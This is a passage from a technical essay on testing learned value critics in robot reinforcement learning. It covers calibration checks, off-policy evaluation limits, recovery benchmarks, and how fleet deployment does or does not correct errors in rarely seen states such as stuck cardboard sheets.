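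DistAL can penalise a recovery even when its outcome is well known. Suppose putting a sheet back takes 500 steps, and each is penalised by 0.4 more than an ordinary folding step because the images are unusual. The extra penalty totals 200. If the recovery lowers the chance of failure from 0.95 to 0.40 and the failure penalty is 300, the expected failure penalty falls by only 0.55 × 300 = 165. Continuing the failing fold therefore scores higher, unless it soon produces unusual images too. O'Mahoney and Havoutis acknowledge that their reward may penalise a new but successful recovery. They keep the failure penalty partly for this reason, but did not test how large it needs to be.

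LWD uses a base quantile of 0.6 while the log is fixed and 0.9 once the robots are collecting new data, which suggests that caution is most useful when new attempts can't expose an overestimate. A fleet that retrains in rounds could do something similar by allowing more optimism where a failed attempt would do little harm. Within a fixed log, a good new recovery and a bad new behavior can both have only a handful of examples and equally uncertain value estimates, and no choice of penalty will separate them.

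## Testing a critic before training on its labels

Engineers can test a critic by training a policy on its labels and counting the robot's successes, but this is slow and the result is hard to interpret. *ValueFormer* (2026), which trained a critic for a robot at a restaurant sandwich station, tried two ways of weighting the training data by the critic's output. Each raised completion from 70% to 85%, but with a sample size of 20, that gain could have been due to chance. Reliably distinguishing 70% from 85% takes about 120 attempts per policy. Testing the critic directly on recorded episodes is much faster, but the test is useful only if it measures what policy training uses.

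### Values, stages and actions

A critic can be right about the chance of success, about which stage of a task comes later, or about which of two actions is better in the same state. Policy training depends mainly on ranking actions within a state, because the policy improves there only if better actions are more likely to get a positive label.

Suppose a critic is correct in all 990 ordinary episodes and wrong only about the stuck sheets. One second after the robot carries on, the camera shows what looks like a normal half-folded sheet, and the critic estimates a value of 0.85 instead of 0.05. One second after the robot starts to put a sheet back, the critic correctly estimates 0.60. Both actions start from the same state, so the starting estimate cancels out of the comparison. The critic therefore rates carrying on 0.25 higher than putting the sheet back, when it should rate it 0.55 lower.

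Two common tests, average error and stage order, would miss this. If one frame in 6,000 is affected, the critic's average error rises by about 0.0001. A test of stage order normally uses successful episodes, and this critic orders the stages of an ordinary fold correctly.

Ranking actions is difficult even in common states. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves that the effect of one action on Q is proportional to the length of the time step. At 50 commands a second, a single command hardly changes the outcome, so a small error in Q can reverse the ranking of two commands. Action chunks help because each choice lasts longer.

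### Five measurements of a value curve

Xia and colleagues tried to judge critics by the shape of their value curves. Their critic receives three camera views, the instruction and a compressed record of earlier frames, which should help when two stages of a task look alike. It predicts a distribution over 256 bins, and its training target is

V( s(t) ) ← 1 − (steps remaining + failure penalty) / 5,000

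The penalty applies only to failed episodes, and the target cannot leave the range from 0 to 1. The team then measured five things:

- **Midpoint ordering rate** takes the value halfway through each subtask and gives the share of neighbouring subtasks in which the later one has the higher value.
- **Bump ratio** is the share of steps in a successful episode at which the value drops by more than a small tolerance.
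- **Bump magnitude** is the average size of the drops, counting a step without a drop as zero.
- **Error sensitivity** starts from the values before an annotated mistake and projects how they would have continued under normal progress. It is the largest shortfall from that projection during the mistake.
- **Error slope** is the rate at which the shortfall grows while the mistake lasts.

The team trained three critics that differed in how many past frames they received, and then trained policies on the labels from each.

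| | No history | 5 past frames | 30 past frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint ordering rate (higher is better) | 95.2 | 95.6 | 95.1 |
| Bump ratio (lower is better) | 0.073 | 0.067 | 0.069 |
| Bump magnitude (lower is better) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Error sensitivity (higher is better) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 35.8 |
| Error slope (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Chip insertion success | 28% | 46% | 30% |
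| Block disassembly success | 44% | 60% | 42% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that the measurements predict how well a policy will do, and recommend using them to choose a critic before expensive training. The critic with five past frames did best on four of the five measurements and on both tasks. But the other two critics swapped places between the tasks, with gaps of only two points, so the table shows one critic beating two others that were about equal. A measurement unrelated to success would pick the best of the three critics by chance one time in three. The five measurements are also not independent evidence, since they all come from the same value curves.

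Stage order was nearly the same for all three critics, so it could hardly have predicted the 18-point difference in chip insertion. The critic with 30 past frames scored best on bump magnitude but did poorly on both tasks. Error sensitivity separated the best critic most clearly, and I expect it to matter most for false positive labels.

However, this measurement can give a critic a good score even if its value never falls during a long mistake, because the shortfall keeps growing when the value merely levels off. None of the five measurements compares two actions from the same state.

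The labelling rule also affects the results, in ways that no score for the critic alone could have predicted. As in the team's test of corrections, a strict rule (the top 30% of samples by their gain over 20 frames) worked better for chip insertion, while a soft rule (the top 50% by their gain over 60 frames) worked better for block disassembly. Strict labels reduced insertion errors but could also remove good examples of routine grasping, and more attempts then failed early.

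Value labels were still useful overall. The team trained policies on 10, 50 and 120 hours of mixed-quality data. Plain imitation gained little beyond 50 hours, while policies trained with value labels kept improving. The labels raised offline success over imitation by 26 points on chip insertion and 34 on block disassembly.

### Comparing values with held-out returns

Engineers already use held-out episodes to detect memorisation, and they can also use them to check a critic's absolute values directly. If a critic is well calibrated, about 90% of the moments it values at 0.90 lead to success.

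Suppose the critic gives 0.90 to the moment after the lift in all 1,000 episodes, including the ten with stuck sheets. The expected success rate is

(990 × 0.90 + 10 × 0.16) / 1,000 = 0.893

The gap of 0.007 is smaller than the standard error of about 0.01, so the critic passes. If the engineers hold out only a fifth of the episodes, the held-out set has about a one in ten chance of containing no stuck sheets.

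*Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that succeeded 86% of the time, with 95% of its failures in a quarter of the starting positions. That is a failure rate of about 53% in that quarter and 1% elsewhere. A critic that predicted 0.86 for every start would be perfectly calibrated on average, but engineers could not use it to find where the robot fails.

The log often contains the information, though. If the critic's 0.90 is right, the ten stuck-sheets episodes, taken separately, should contain about nine successes. If only two succeeded, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 0.90 would produce two or fewer successes in less than one in a million logs. It is harder to know which episodes to group together. One practical way to find out is to watch the failures that the critic had valued highly. Here there would be about 107 of them, 99 from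 ordinary folding and eight with stuck sheets, and a person could watch them all in a day or two.

Calibration does not test whether the critic ranks actions correctly. Each logged moment has only one continuation, so its return cannot show what another action would have achieved. The returns also reflect the policy that collected the data rather than the one the engineers are about to deploy.

### Estimating a new policy from old episodes

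Off-policy evaluation tries to close that gap by estimating how a new policy would perform from episodes that other policies produced. One method, importance sampling, weights each logged episode by how much more likely the new policy π was than the data policy β to choose its actions:

weight = [ π(a₁ | s₁) / β(a₁ | s₁) ] × [ π(a₂ | s₂) / β(a₂ | s₂) ] × …

This can work for a single decision. If the new policy always puts a sheet back and the data policy did so 20% of the time, each logged recovery gets a weight of five and each case where the robot carried on gets a weight of zero. The estimate then rests on two episodes, which is a small but not unreasonable sample.

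Over a whole task the weights become extreme. Suppose a five-minute task has 300 action chunks, and a new policy always makes one particular choice at each chunk. If the data policy made the same choice 99% of the time, about 5% of the logged episodes would match the new policy throughout. At 80%, about one episode in 10²⁹ would match. The formula also needs action probabilities, which are not readily available from flow-matching policies.

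The alternative is to learn the new policy's values by bootstrapping, and here the theory is discouraging. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider a generous case. A known list of d features describes every state and action, the true Q of every policy is an exact weighted sum of those features, and the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. They prove that some tasks with H steps still require on the order of

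(d / 2)ᴴ samples

to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error. With ten features and 20 steps, that is about 95 trillion. The cause is that errors can multiply from one step to the next, whereas the constant bias described earlier only adds up. With a single step, the same assumptions make the problem easy.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a different barrier. Even when tasks are very short and the data cover the new policy's behaviour well in the usual theoretical sense, the number of samples needed grows at least with the cube root of the number of possible states. With camera images, the number of possible states is practically unlimited.

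These are worst cases, and nobody has shown that folding boxes is one of them. Fleets also log whole episodes instead of isolated steps. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (2024) shows that whole episodes can make it feasible to learn a good policy, under strong assumptions about the features and the coverage. But it cites an exponential lower bound for evaluating a policy from whole episodes when only that policy's values fit the features. According to Wang, Foster and Kakade, evaluation becomes practical if the data come from a policy close to the new one. The policies may be close enough for ordinary folding from one round to the next, but this is least likely in a rare state where training has just changed what the robot does.

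### A workflow that avoids the estimate

In *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) cite studies in which no off-policy evaluation method was reliable across tasks. They argue that engineers tuning a system only need to know which version of a policy is better, not how good it is. Their workflow applies mainly to conservative Q-learning and checks for two signs during training.

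If the average Q of the logged actions rises and then falls, the critic is overfitting, and engineers should deploy the policy from around the peak. If the training error stays high and a larger network reduces it, the critic is underfitting. In one simulated task, the estimated error in Q was 30 to 60, while the largest possible difference between two policies was 30, so the critic was clearly underfitting.

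The signs were useful on real robots. On two tasks, putting a lid on a pot and opening a drawer, the initial policies succeeded in 0 of 12 attempts each. The team diagnosed underfitting and enlarged the policy network, which raised success to 9 of 12 on the lid task and 8 of 12 on the drawer task. On a pick-and-place task, the average Q-value rose and then fell. The policy saved just after the peak succeeded in 7 of 9 attempts, and the other saved versions they tried succeeded in at most 4.

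The workflow has two drawbacks for a fleet critic. The fall in Q comes from the conservative penalty, so it shouldn't be expected in a critic that fits recorded returns, like RECAP's. Averaging Q also hides the critic's values in rare states, just as averaging the error hides its errors there.

### Benchmarks with failures and recoveries

In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test set of 2,792 episodes from 35 simulated and real tasks. Some episodes come in matched groups. The episodes in each group start from the same kind of mistake but differ in whether the robot carries on without correcting it, corrects it, or tries to correct it and fails.

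The value should fall at the mistake and should not rise while the robot continues without correcting it. It should rise during an attempted recovery, then keep rising if the recovery works and fall if it doesn't. A model gets credit for a branch only if every part of the curve moves in the right direction. The table compares this score with three easier ones, all multiplied by 100.

| Source of the values | Successes ranked above failures | Order over time | Order when the video also plays backwards | Failure and recovery |
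|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 52.3 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 16.8 |
| Straight rising line | 51.3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TOPReward-32B | 59.8 | 93.6 | 25.3 | 16.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90.4 | 98.5 | 96.2 | 32.5 |
| Robo-Dopamine-8B 2.0 | 86.4 | 93.1 | 93.7 | 38.8 |

A critic that ignores the images and outputs values that rise with elapsed time would get a perfect score for order over time, a perfect midpoint ordering rate, and no bumps. TOPReward, which takes its score from a vision-language model's confidence that the task is complete, comes close to that pattern and does slightly worse than random numbers on recoveries.

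Given one demonstration of each task, Robo-Dopamine had the highest recovery score of any model in the benchmark. But its value estimate rose in 61% of the episodes in which the robot continued without correcting a mistake. A critic makes the same error when it overrates a robot that keeps folding two sheets that are stuck together.

The benchmark may be too strict in requiring the value to rise during a recovery that later fails, because a good critic could detect early that the attempt was going badly. The models tested were also general-purpose, and none had trained on a large log from the robot it was scoring, so a critic trained on a fleet's own logs might do better.

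A critic can rank whole episodes well and still fail to tell good actions from bad ones. On Memmel and colleagues' benchmark of 27 successes and 27 failures, the reward model Robometer had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the true order, the highest of the models trained on robot data. Yet it was one of the two models mentioned earlier that gave good and bad action chunks similar scores.

### Matched continuations from one state

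Testing whether a critic ranks actions correctly requires at least two continuations from the same state. This is easy in software because a program can copy the state. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, with an agent that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. They took different actions from the same state, ran three continuations after each to estimate its chance of success, and checked whether the critic ranked the resulting states in the same order as those estimates.

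The critic ordered only 57% of 195 pairs of actions correctly, but it was right on 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none. The agent succeeded 70.4% of the time when it chose actions by the critic's values, compared with 56.9% when it chose by majority vote. A critic that misranks many pairs can therefore still be useful if it is right when the choice matters.

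The 57% probably understates the critic's accuracy, because three continuations per action give a noisy measure of which action is better. If two actions have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the worse one will succeed more often in over a third of the comparisons that don't tie. Even a perfect critic would score only about 63% on such pairs.

Engineers can't copy a physical state on a robot, but they can compare matched recordings. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) compared cases from the same task at the same time step, so a predictor could not do well by recognising the task or counting time steps. The internal features of existing VLAs still predicted success.

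The stuck sheets are a good candidate for a staged version, because the two responses have very different outcomes:

1. An operator places two stuck sheets in the gripper, with the arm in a fixed position, and prepares 20 matched pairs of starts. The cardboard, lighting and camera are the same within a pair and vary between pairs.
2. From one start in each pair the robot carries on folding, and from the other it puts one sheet back. A coin toss decides which comes first. The same operator or script controls both, so that the critic cannot tell them apart by recognising a human's style of movement.
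3. Every attempt runs to the end without a rescue, and a person records whether the box is good.
4. The engineers run the critic on all 40 recordings, none of which it has trained on, using the lookahead and threshold that they plan to use for the policy.

If the true success rates are 0.60 and 0.05, about 12 of the recoveries and one of the other attempts should produce a good box. That difference is enough to confirm which response is better.

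For each pair, the engineers compare the average advantage from the start until the extra sheet is back on the pile, using the same number of seconds of folding from the other recording. They should also count the labels, because RECAP applies one threshold to the whole task. Both responses can be in the right order and still get the same label. Some possible results (invented, like the rest of the example) would point to different repairs:

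| Pairs in which the recovery scores higher | Carrying on mostly labelled | Recovery mostly labelled | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 20 | Positive | Negative | The critic takes the double sheet for normal folding |
| 11 of 20 | Mixed | Mixed | The critic cannot tell the two responses apart |
| 18 of 20 | Negative | Negative | The threshold is too strict for this state |
| 18 of 20 | Negative | Positive | None found |

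A critic guessing at random would get 15 or more pairs right only 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable minimum. Like *ALOE*'s check on actions outside the data, this test evaluates the critic on individual actions, but in this test both responses in a pair look like purposeful work.

If the critic mistakes the double sheet for normal folding, giving it earlier camera frames may help, because they show the lift. If the threshold causes the error, the engineers can label the recoveries positive by hand, as RECAP does for corrections. Until the critic passes, they can omit the label for these moments, as RECAP does at random during training. They can test each new version of the critic on the same 40 recordings, as long as nobody adds those recordings to its training data.

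## Whether further deployment corrects the error

Engineers may deploy a policy despite doubts about its critic, expecting deployment to expose the critic's mistakes. The policy would repeat an action that the critic overrates, the action would fail, a person would mark the episode as a failure, and the next critic would learn a lower estimate from that episode. This can work when the problem is frequent, as in the collar test, where every episode began with the same difficulty. Each of these steps is less certain in a state that the robots rarely reach. Deployment also doesn't correct estimates that are too low for good actions, because the policy stops trying those actions.

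### How often a rare state returns

If a state occurs in one episode out of 1,000, and the episodes are independent, the chance that it never appears in n episodes is 0.999ⁿ.

| Data collected | Episodes | Average visits to the state | Chance of no visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of T-shirt folding with RECAP | 300 | 0.3 | 74% |
| One round of chip insertion with Robo-ValueRL | 500 | 0.5 | 61% |
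| One round of box assembly with RECAP | 960 | 0.96 | 38% |
| Two rounds of box assembly | 1,920 | 1.9 | 15% |
| One day's run with 96 robots | 9,834 | 9.8 | 0.005% |

A fleet needs about 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of at least one visit. Rare states may also cluster. A damp batch of cardboard could produce ten pairs of stuck sheets in an afternoon and none for the next month, so the chance that a round contains no visits would be higher than the table shows.

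If the overrated action leads into the rare state, the error can speed up its own correction, because the robots make the mistake more often and so produce data on it sooner. With 40% of actions labelled positive, false labels can make an action up to 2.5 times as common. At that maximum rate, a mistake that used to occur once in 1,000 episodes would have only a 9% chance of not appearing in 960 episodes. This doesn't help if the state has an outside cause, such as a warped sheet from the supplier.

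### Failures that change the estimate too little

When the robot reaches the state again, an operator may rescue the episode, and the log then records a success, which raises the estimate. In box assembly, only 600 of the 960 trials in each round were fully autonomous. A state that occurs in one trial in 1,000 has a 55% chance of appearing in none of those 600. Yu and colleagues keep the evidence of failure by also storing the part of the episode before each takeover as a failed attempt.

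Older data can outweigh a new failure even if nobody intervenes. For a critic that averages recorded outcomes,

remaining error = original error × old visits / (old visits + new visits)

Take the bad grip from earlier, which had a true value of 0.30 and a logged value of 0.87 because operators had rescued so many attempts. Suppose the log contains 100 such visits and each new round adds 20 without a rescue. The estimate falls to 0.78 after one round and 0.59 after five. It would take 24 rounds to come within 0.10 of the true value. (These numbers are invented, like those for the stuck sheets.)

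*Learning from Fleet Experience* shows how unbalanced a real log can be. For its RECAP baseline on phone packaging, the team combined 978 older trajectories, all successful, with 458 new ones, of which 87 had failed. Failures made up only 6% of the data. The success rate fell from 79.2% to 75.0% after one round of training. On the other four tasks, it rose on three and fell slightly on one. Both decreases could be due to chance, and the team did not vary the mix of old and new data, so the old successes may not have caused them.

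Deleting old episodes would give new failures more weight, but it would also remove rare recoveries. The study's own method keeps a moving window of successful episodes. For phone packaging, the window holds about 100 episodes for every four robots, or roughly 400 for a fleet of 16. A recovery that appears once in 1,000 episodes would usually be missing from the window.

More data does not correct the value of an ambiguous image either. In the earlier example, two stuck sheets looked exactly like one folded sheet, and the shared image had a value of about −30 because 99% of the cases were harmless. If the robot lifted two sheets 2.5 times as often, the correct average for that image would fall only to −32. The score for lifting two sheets would drop from +20 to +18, and RECAP could keep labelling the mistake positive in every round.

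### When a failure does not correct the target

*DisCor* (Kumar, Gupta and Levine, 2020) uses the term **corrective feedback** for the process by which acting on a wrong estimate produces the data that correct it. This process works well in one-step tasks, where the reward itself is the training target.

If a bootstrapped critic's estimate for the next state is wrong, more visits to the current state only make the critic fit the wrong target more closely. The error goes away only after training corrects the estimate for the next state, which the policy may visit much less often.

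Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a tree of seven states. Every episode starts at the top and ends at one of four bottom states, where the reward arrives. Correct values have to spread upwards from the bottom states, but the policy visits each of these less often than the top. The network also treats some states as similar, so updating one state's value towards a bad target can make another state's correct value wrong.

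They prove that this can be extremely slow. In some tasks with 2ᴴ states, Q-learning needs at least on the order of

γ⁻ᴴ

complete fitting steps to find the correct values, if it finds them at all. With γ = 0.9 and H = 100, that is about 38,000 steps. The result holds even when the critic can represent the correct values almost perfectly and has every possible transition to learn from, so exploration is not the obstacle. It is a worst case, but the team also measured the problem in small simulated tasks whose true values they knew. With bootstrapped targets, there were long periods in which errors tended to grow in the states that the policy visited most. With true rewards, errors shrank in those states until learning had converged.

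Their remedy gives less weight to transitions whose targets are probably wrong. A second network estimates the accumulated error, Δ, of each value:

Δ(s, a) ← | Q(s, a) − target | + γ × Δ(s′, a′)

weight of a transition ∝ exp( −γ × Δ(s′, a′) / τ )

Here a′ is the highest-valued action in the next state, and τ controls how strongly the weights differ. On ten simulated manipulation tasks learned together, DisCor's success rate was about 1.5 times that of the same algorithm without the weights. An older method, which trains most often on the transitions with the largest gap between estimate and target, performed poorly on the team's manipulation tasks. Replaying surprising failures more often can therefore make a bootstrapped critic worse if the targets are wrong. DisCor may also have trouble in rare states, because the network that estimates Δ has few examples there too.

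RECAP's critic has an advantage in correcting errors because a failed episode supplies a true outcome for every state in it. But the outcomes come from a mixture of old policies and human actions, which *ALOE* notes may not match any single policy that a robot could run. ALOE's bootstrapped estimates avoid this problem, but bootstrapping can weaken corrective feedback. Recorded returns are probably safer when the policy has changed little since the old data was collected, and bootstrapping becomes more attractive as the policy changes.

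### Good actions that the policy stops trying

In the earlier log of ten stuck-sheets episodes, the robot put a sheet back in two. The true chance of success after this recovery is 0.60, so there is a 36% chance that both attempts succeeded. In that case, a critic that averages outcomes would rate the recovery at 1. If the next policy then tries the recovery every time, and six of ten new cases succeed, the estimate falls to 8/12, or 0.67, and the error shrinks from 0.40 to about 0.07 in one round.

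There is also a 16% chance that both logged recoveries failed. The critic then rates the recovery at 0, and the next policy keeps folding in all ten new cases. The two failed recoveries are still the only ones in the log, so the estimate will stay at 0 through further rounds unless something makes the robot try the recovery again.

Amin and colleagues describe RECAP's exploration as relatively naive because it relies on randomness in the policy and on human interventions. Random exploration is slow in rare states. If the policy still put a sheet back in 2% of stuck-sheets cases, and ten such cases occurred per round, it would make one attempt every five rounds on average. If the state occurred only once in 1,000 episodes, box assembly would produce one attempt about every 52 rounds at the same 2% rate.

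Operators can fix this kind of error much faster by putting the sheet back themselves, since RECAP labels every correction positive. RECAP also rescores the stored actions in each round, so an old recovery can get a positive label without a new attempt if the critic has improved for some other reason. But rescoring the same recovery will not help if the low estimate comes from two unlucky outcomes, or from an image that still looks like a folded sheet.

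### Results by round

RECAP's policies improved with further deployment. For T-shirt folding, Amin and colleagues collected 300 autonomous trajectories per round on four robots. The first round raised the success rate above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster.

Box assembly improved less steadily. The success rate rose in both rounds, but successes per hour fell after the first round and then roughly doubled in the second. The average attempt must therefore have taken longer after the first round. Slow human corrections, all labelled positive, are one possible cause, though the experiment did not isolate their effect. After two rounds, the robot folded and labelled boxes within the ten-minute limit about 90% of the time, but still had some trouble placing them on the stack.

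These averages cannot show whether the critic's errors in rare states went away. A state that occurs in one episode out of 1,000 can change the overall success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far too little to detect in a few hundred trials.

RECAP restarts the critic and policy from their pre-trained checkpoints in every round to avoid drift, the gradual unwanted changes that build up when each round continues from the last. Restarting discards errors stored only in the previous weights, but training on the old episodes again can reproduce the same errors.

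A restart could also introduce new errors. Deployment tests a policy trained on the previous critic's labels, but the next critic may make errors in different places. In experiments by Ostrovski and colleagues, two networks trained on the same data preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average. RECAP's critics should differ much less, because they share a pre-trained checkpoint and learn from recorded outcomes.

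In Robo-ValueRL, Xia and colleagues also updated the critic in each of three rounds, during which success at chip insertion rose from 46% to 86%. On older data, a loss term kept the add-on network's actions close to those of the frozen original policy, which protected skills the robot already had. The add-on network mostly adjusted actions during difficult stages, such as the insertion itself.

One round of new deployment data did not make up for a weaker critic on chip insertion, which requires precision. After that round, the version whose critic used five past frames succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 40% for the version whose critic used only the current frame. On block disassembly, both versions reached 70%.

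### Up to 96 robots

A larger fleet encounters rare states sooner. The October 2026 study *Learning from Fleet Experience* trained policies with fleets of different sizes and tested each policy 120 times on two robots that had not collected any of the data.

| Robots collecting data | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success at phone packaging | 50.8% | 70.8% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 98.3% |

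Training with four or eight robots left the policy below its starting success rate of 79.2%. The team suggests that small fleets may not collect successes varied enough to match the failures. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets also supplied more data, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of fleet size from the effect of data quantity. The gain from 64 to 96 robots was four more successes in 120 trials, which could be chance.

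The method had no critic, so these results don't directly test whether further deployment corrects value errors. They do show that collecting more successes is not enough to improve the policy. With 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7%. When the team stopped using failures to choose which successes to emphasise, the result was 64.2%, well below the starting policy.

Using failures this way may not help with a new kind of failure. For each failed episode, the system typically selects the ten most similar segments from successful episodes, even if none is a close match. If a robot failed with three sheets stuck together and no robot had ever recovered from that state, the closest matches would probably show ordinary folding, and the system would then train harder on the motion that had just failed.

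Sending new policies to the robots more often did not always help either. With 16 robots, success was 80.0% when the robots received a new policy every 1,500 training steps, 86.7% with updates every 500 steps, and 75.0% with updates every 100. The team suggests that very frequent updates may leave too little experience from each version of the policy.

### The physical cost of finding out

Deployment can show that an action is bad only if a robot performs it. Suppose the 96 robots assembled boxes as fast as they packed phones, about 24 episodes a minute in total, and followed a critic that rated peeling two stuck sheets apart at 0.70 when the correct value was 0.02. If sheets stuck in 1% of episodes, the fleet would attempt this about once every four minutes. In a day of 9,834 episodes, it would make about 98 attempts, and nearly all would fail.

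Most of those failures would be unnecessary. If the estimate of 0.70 were right, four failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. A fleet that waits until the end of the day to retrain would still make the other 94 attempts. Engineers could stop earlier by comparing the critic's estimates with outcomes as they arrive, but they would need to recognise that the failures belong together. Updating more often, as LWD does, can also reduce the number of repeated failures.

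Some failures only waste cardboard, but robots also handle hot drinks, glass and other people's belongings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LWD does not explicitly model execution safety, and say that reliable deployment will need learning and control methods that do. Neither LWD's reward nor RECAP's failure penalty depends on how much damage a failure does, so a spilled espresso and a broken espresso machine would count equally. Even a perfectly accurate critic trained on these rewards would not learn which failures are dangerous.

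The papers on RECAP, LWD, Robo-ValueRL and the 96-robot fleet report no accident traced to a value error. They also report no controlled test of whether the value estimate for an overrated action in a rare state falls over successive rounds.

*OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test in simulation. Its LIBERO-ReAct benchmark disturbs a robot during a task by adding noise to its actions, changing the state of its gripper or moving its arm. In one example, the gripper opens just after grasping an object. An imitation policy then failed the task, while a policy trained with the team's offline reinforcement learning method recovered and finished. The benchmark tests whether the policy can recover but does not check the critic's values. Engineers could use the same disturbances to produce a rare state hundreds of times without damaging anything, and compare the critic's estimates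 with the true outcomes after each round.

Engineers can release a new policy to a few robots first, which limits how many make the same mistake at once. However, a state that occurs in 1 in 1,000 episodes has a 74% chance of never appearing in a 300-episode trial.
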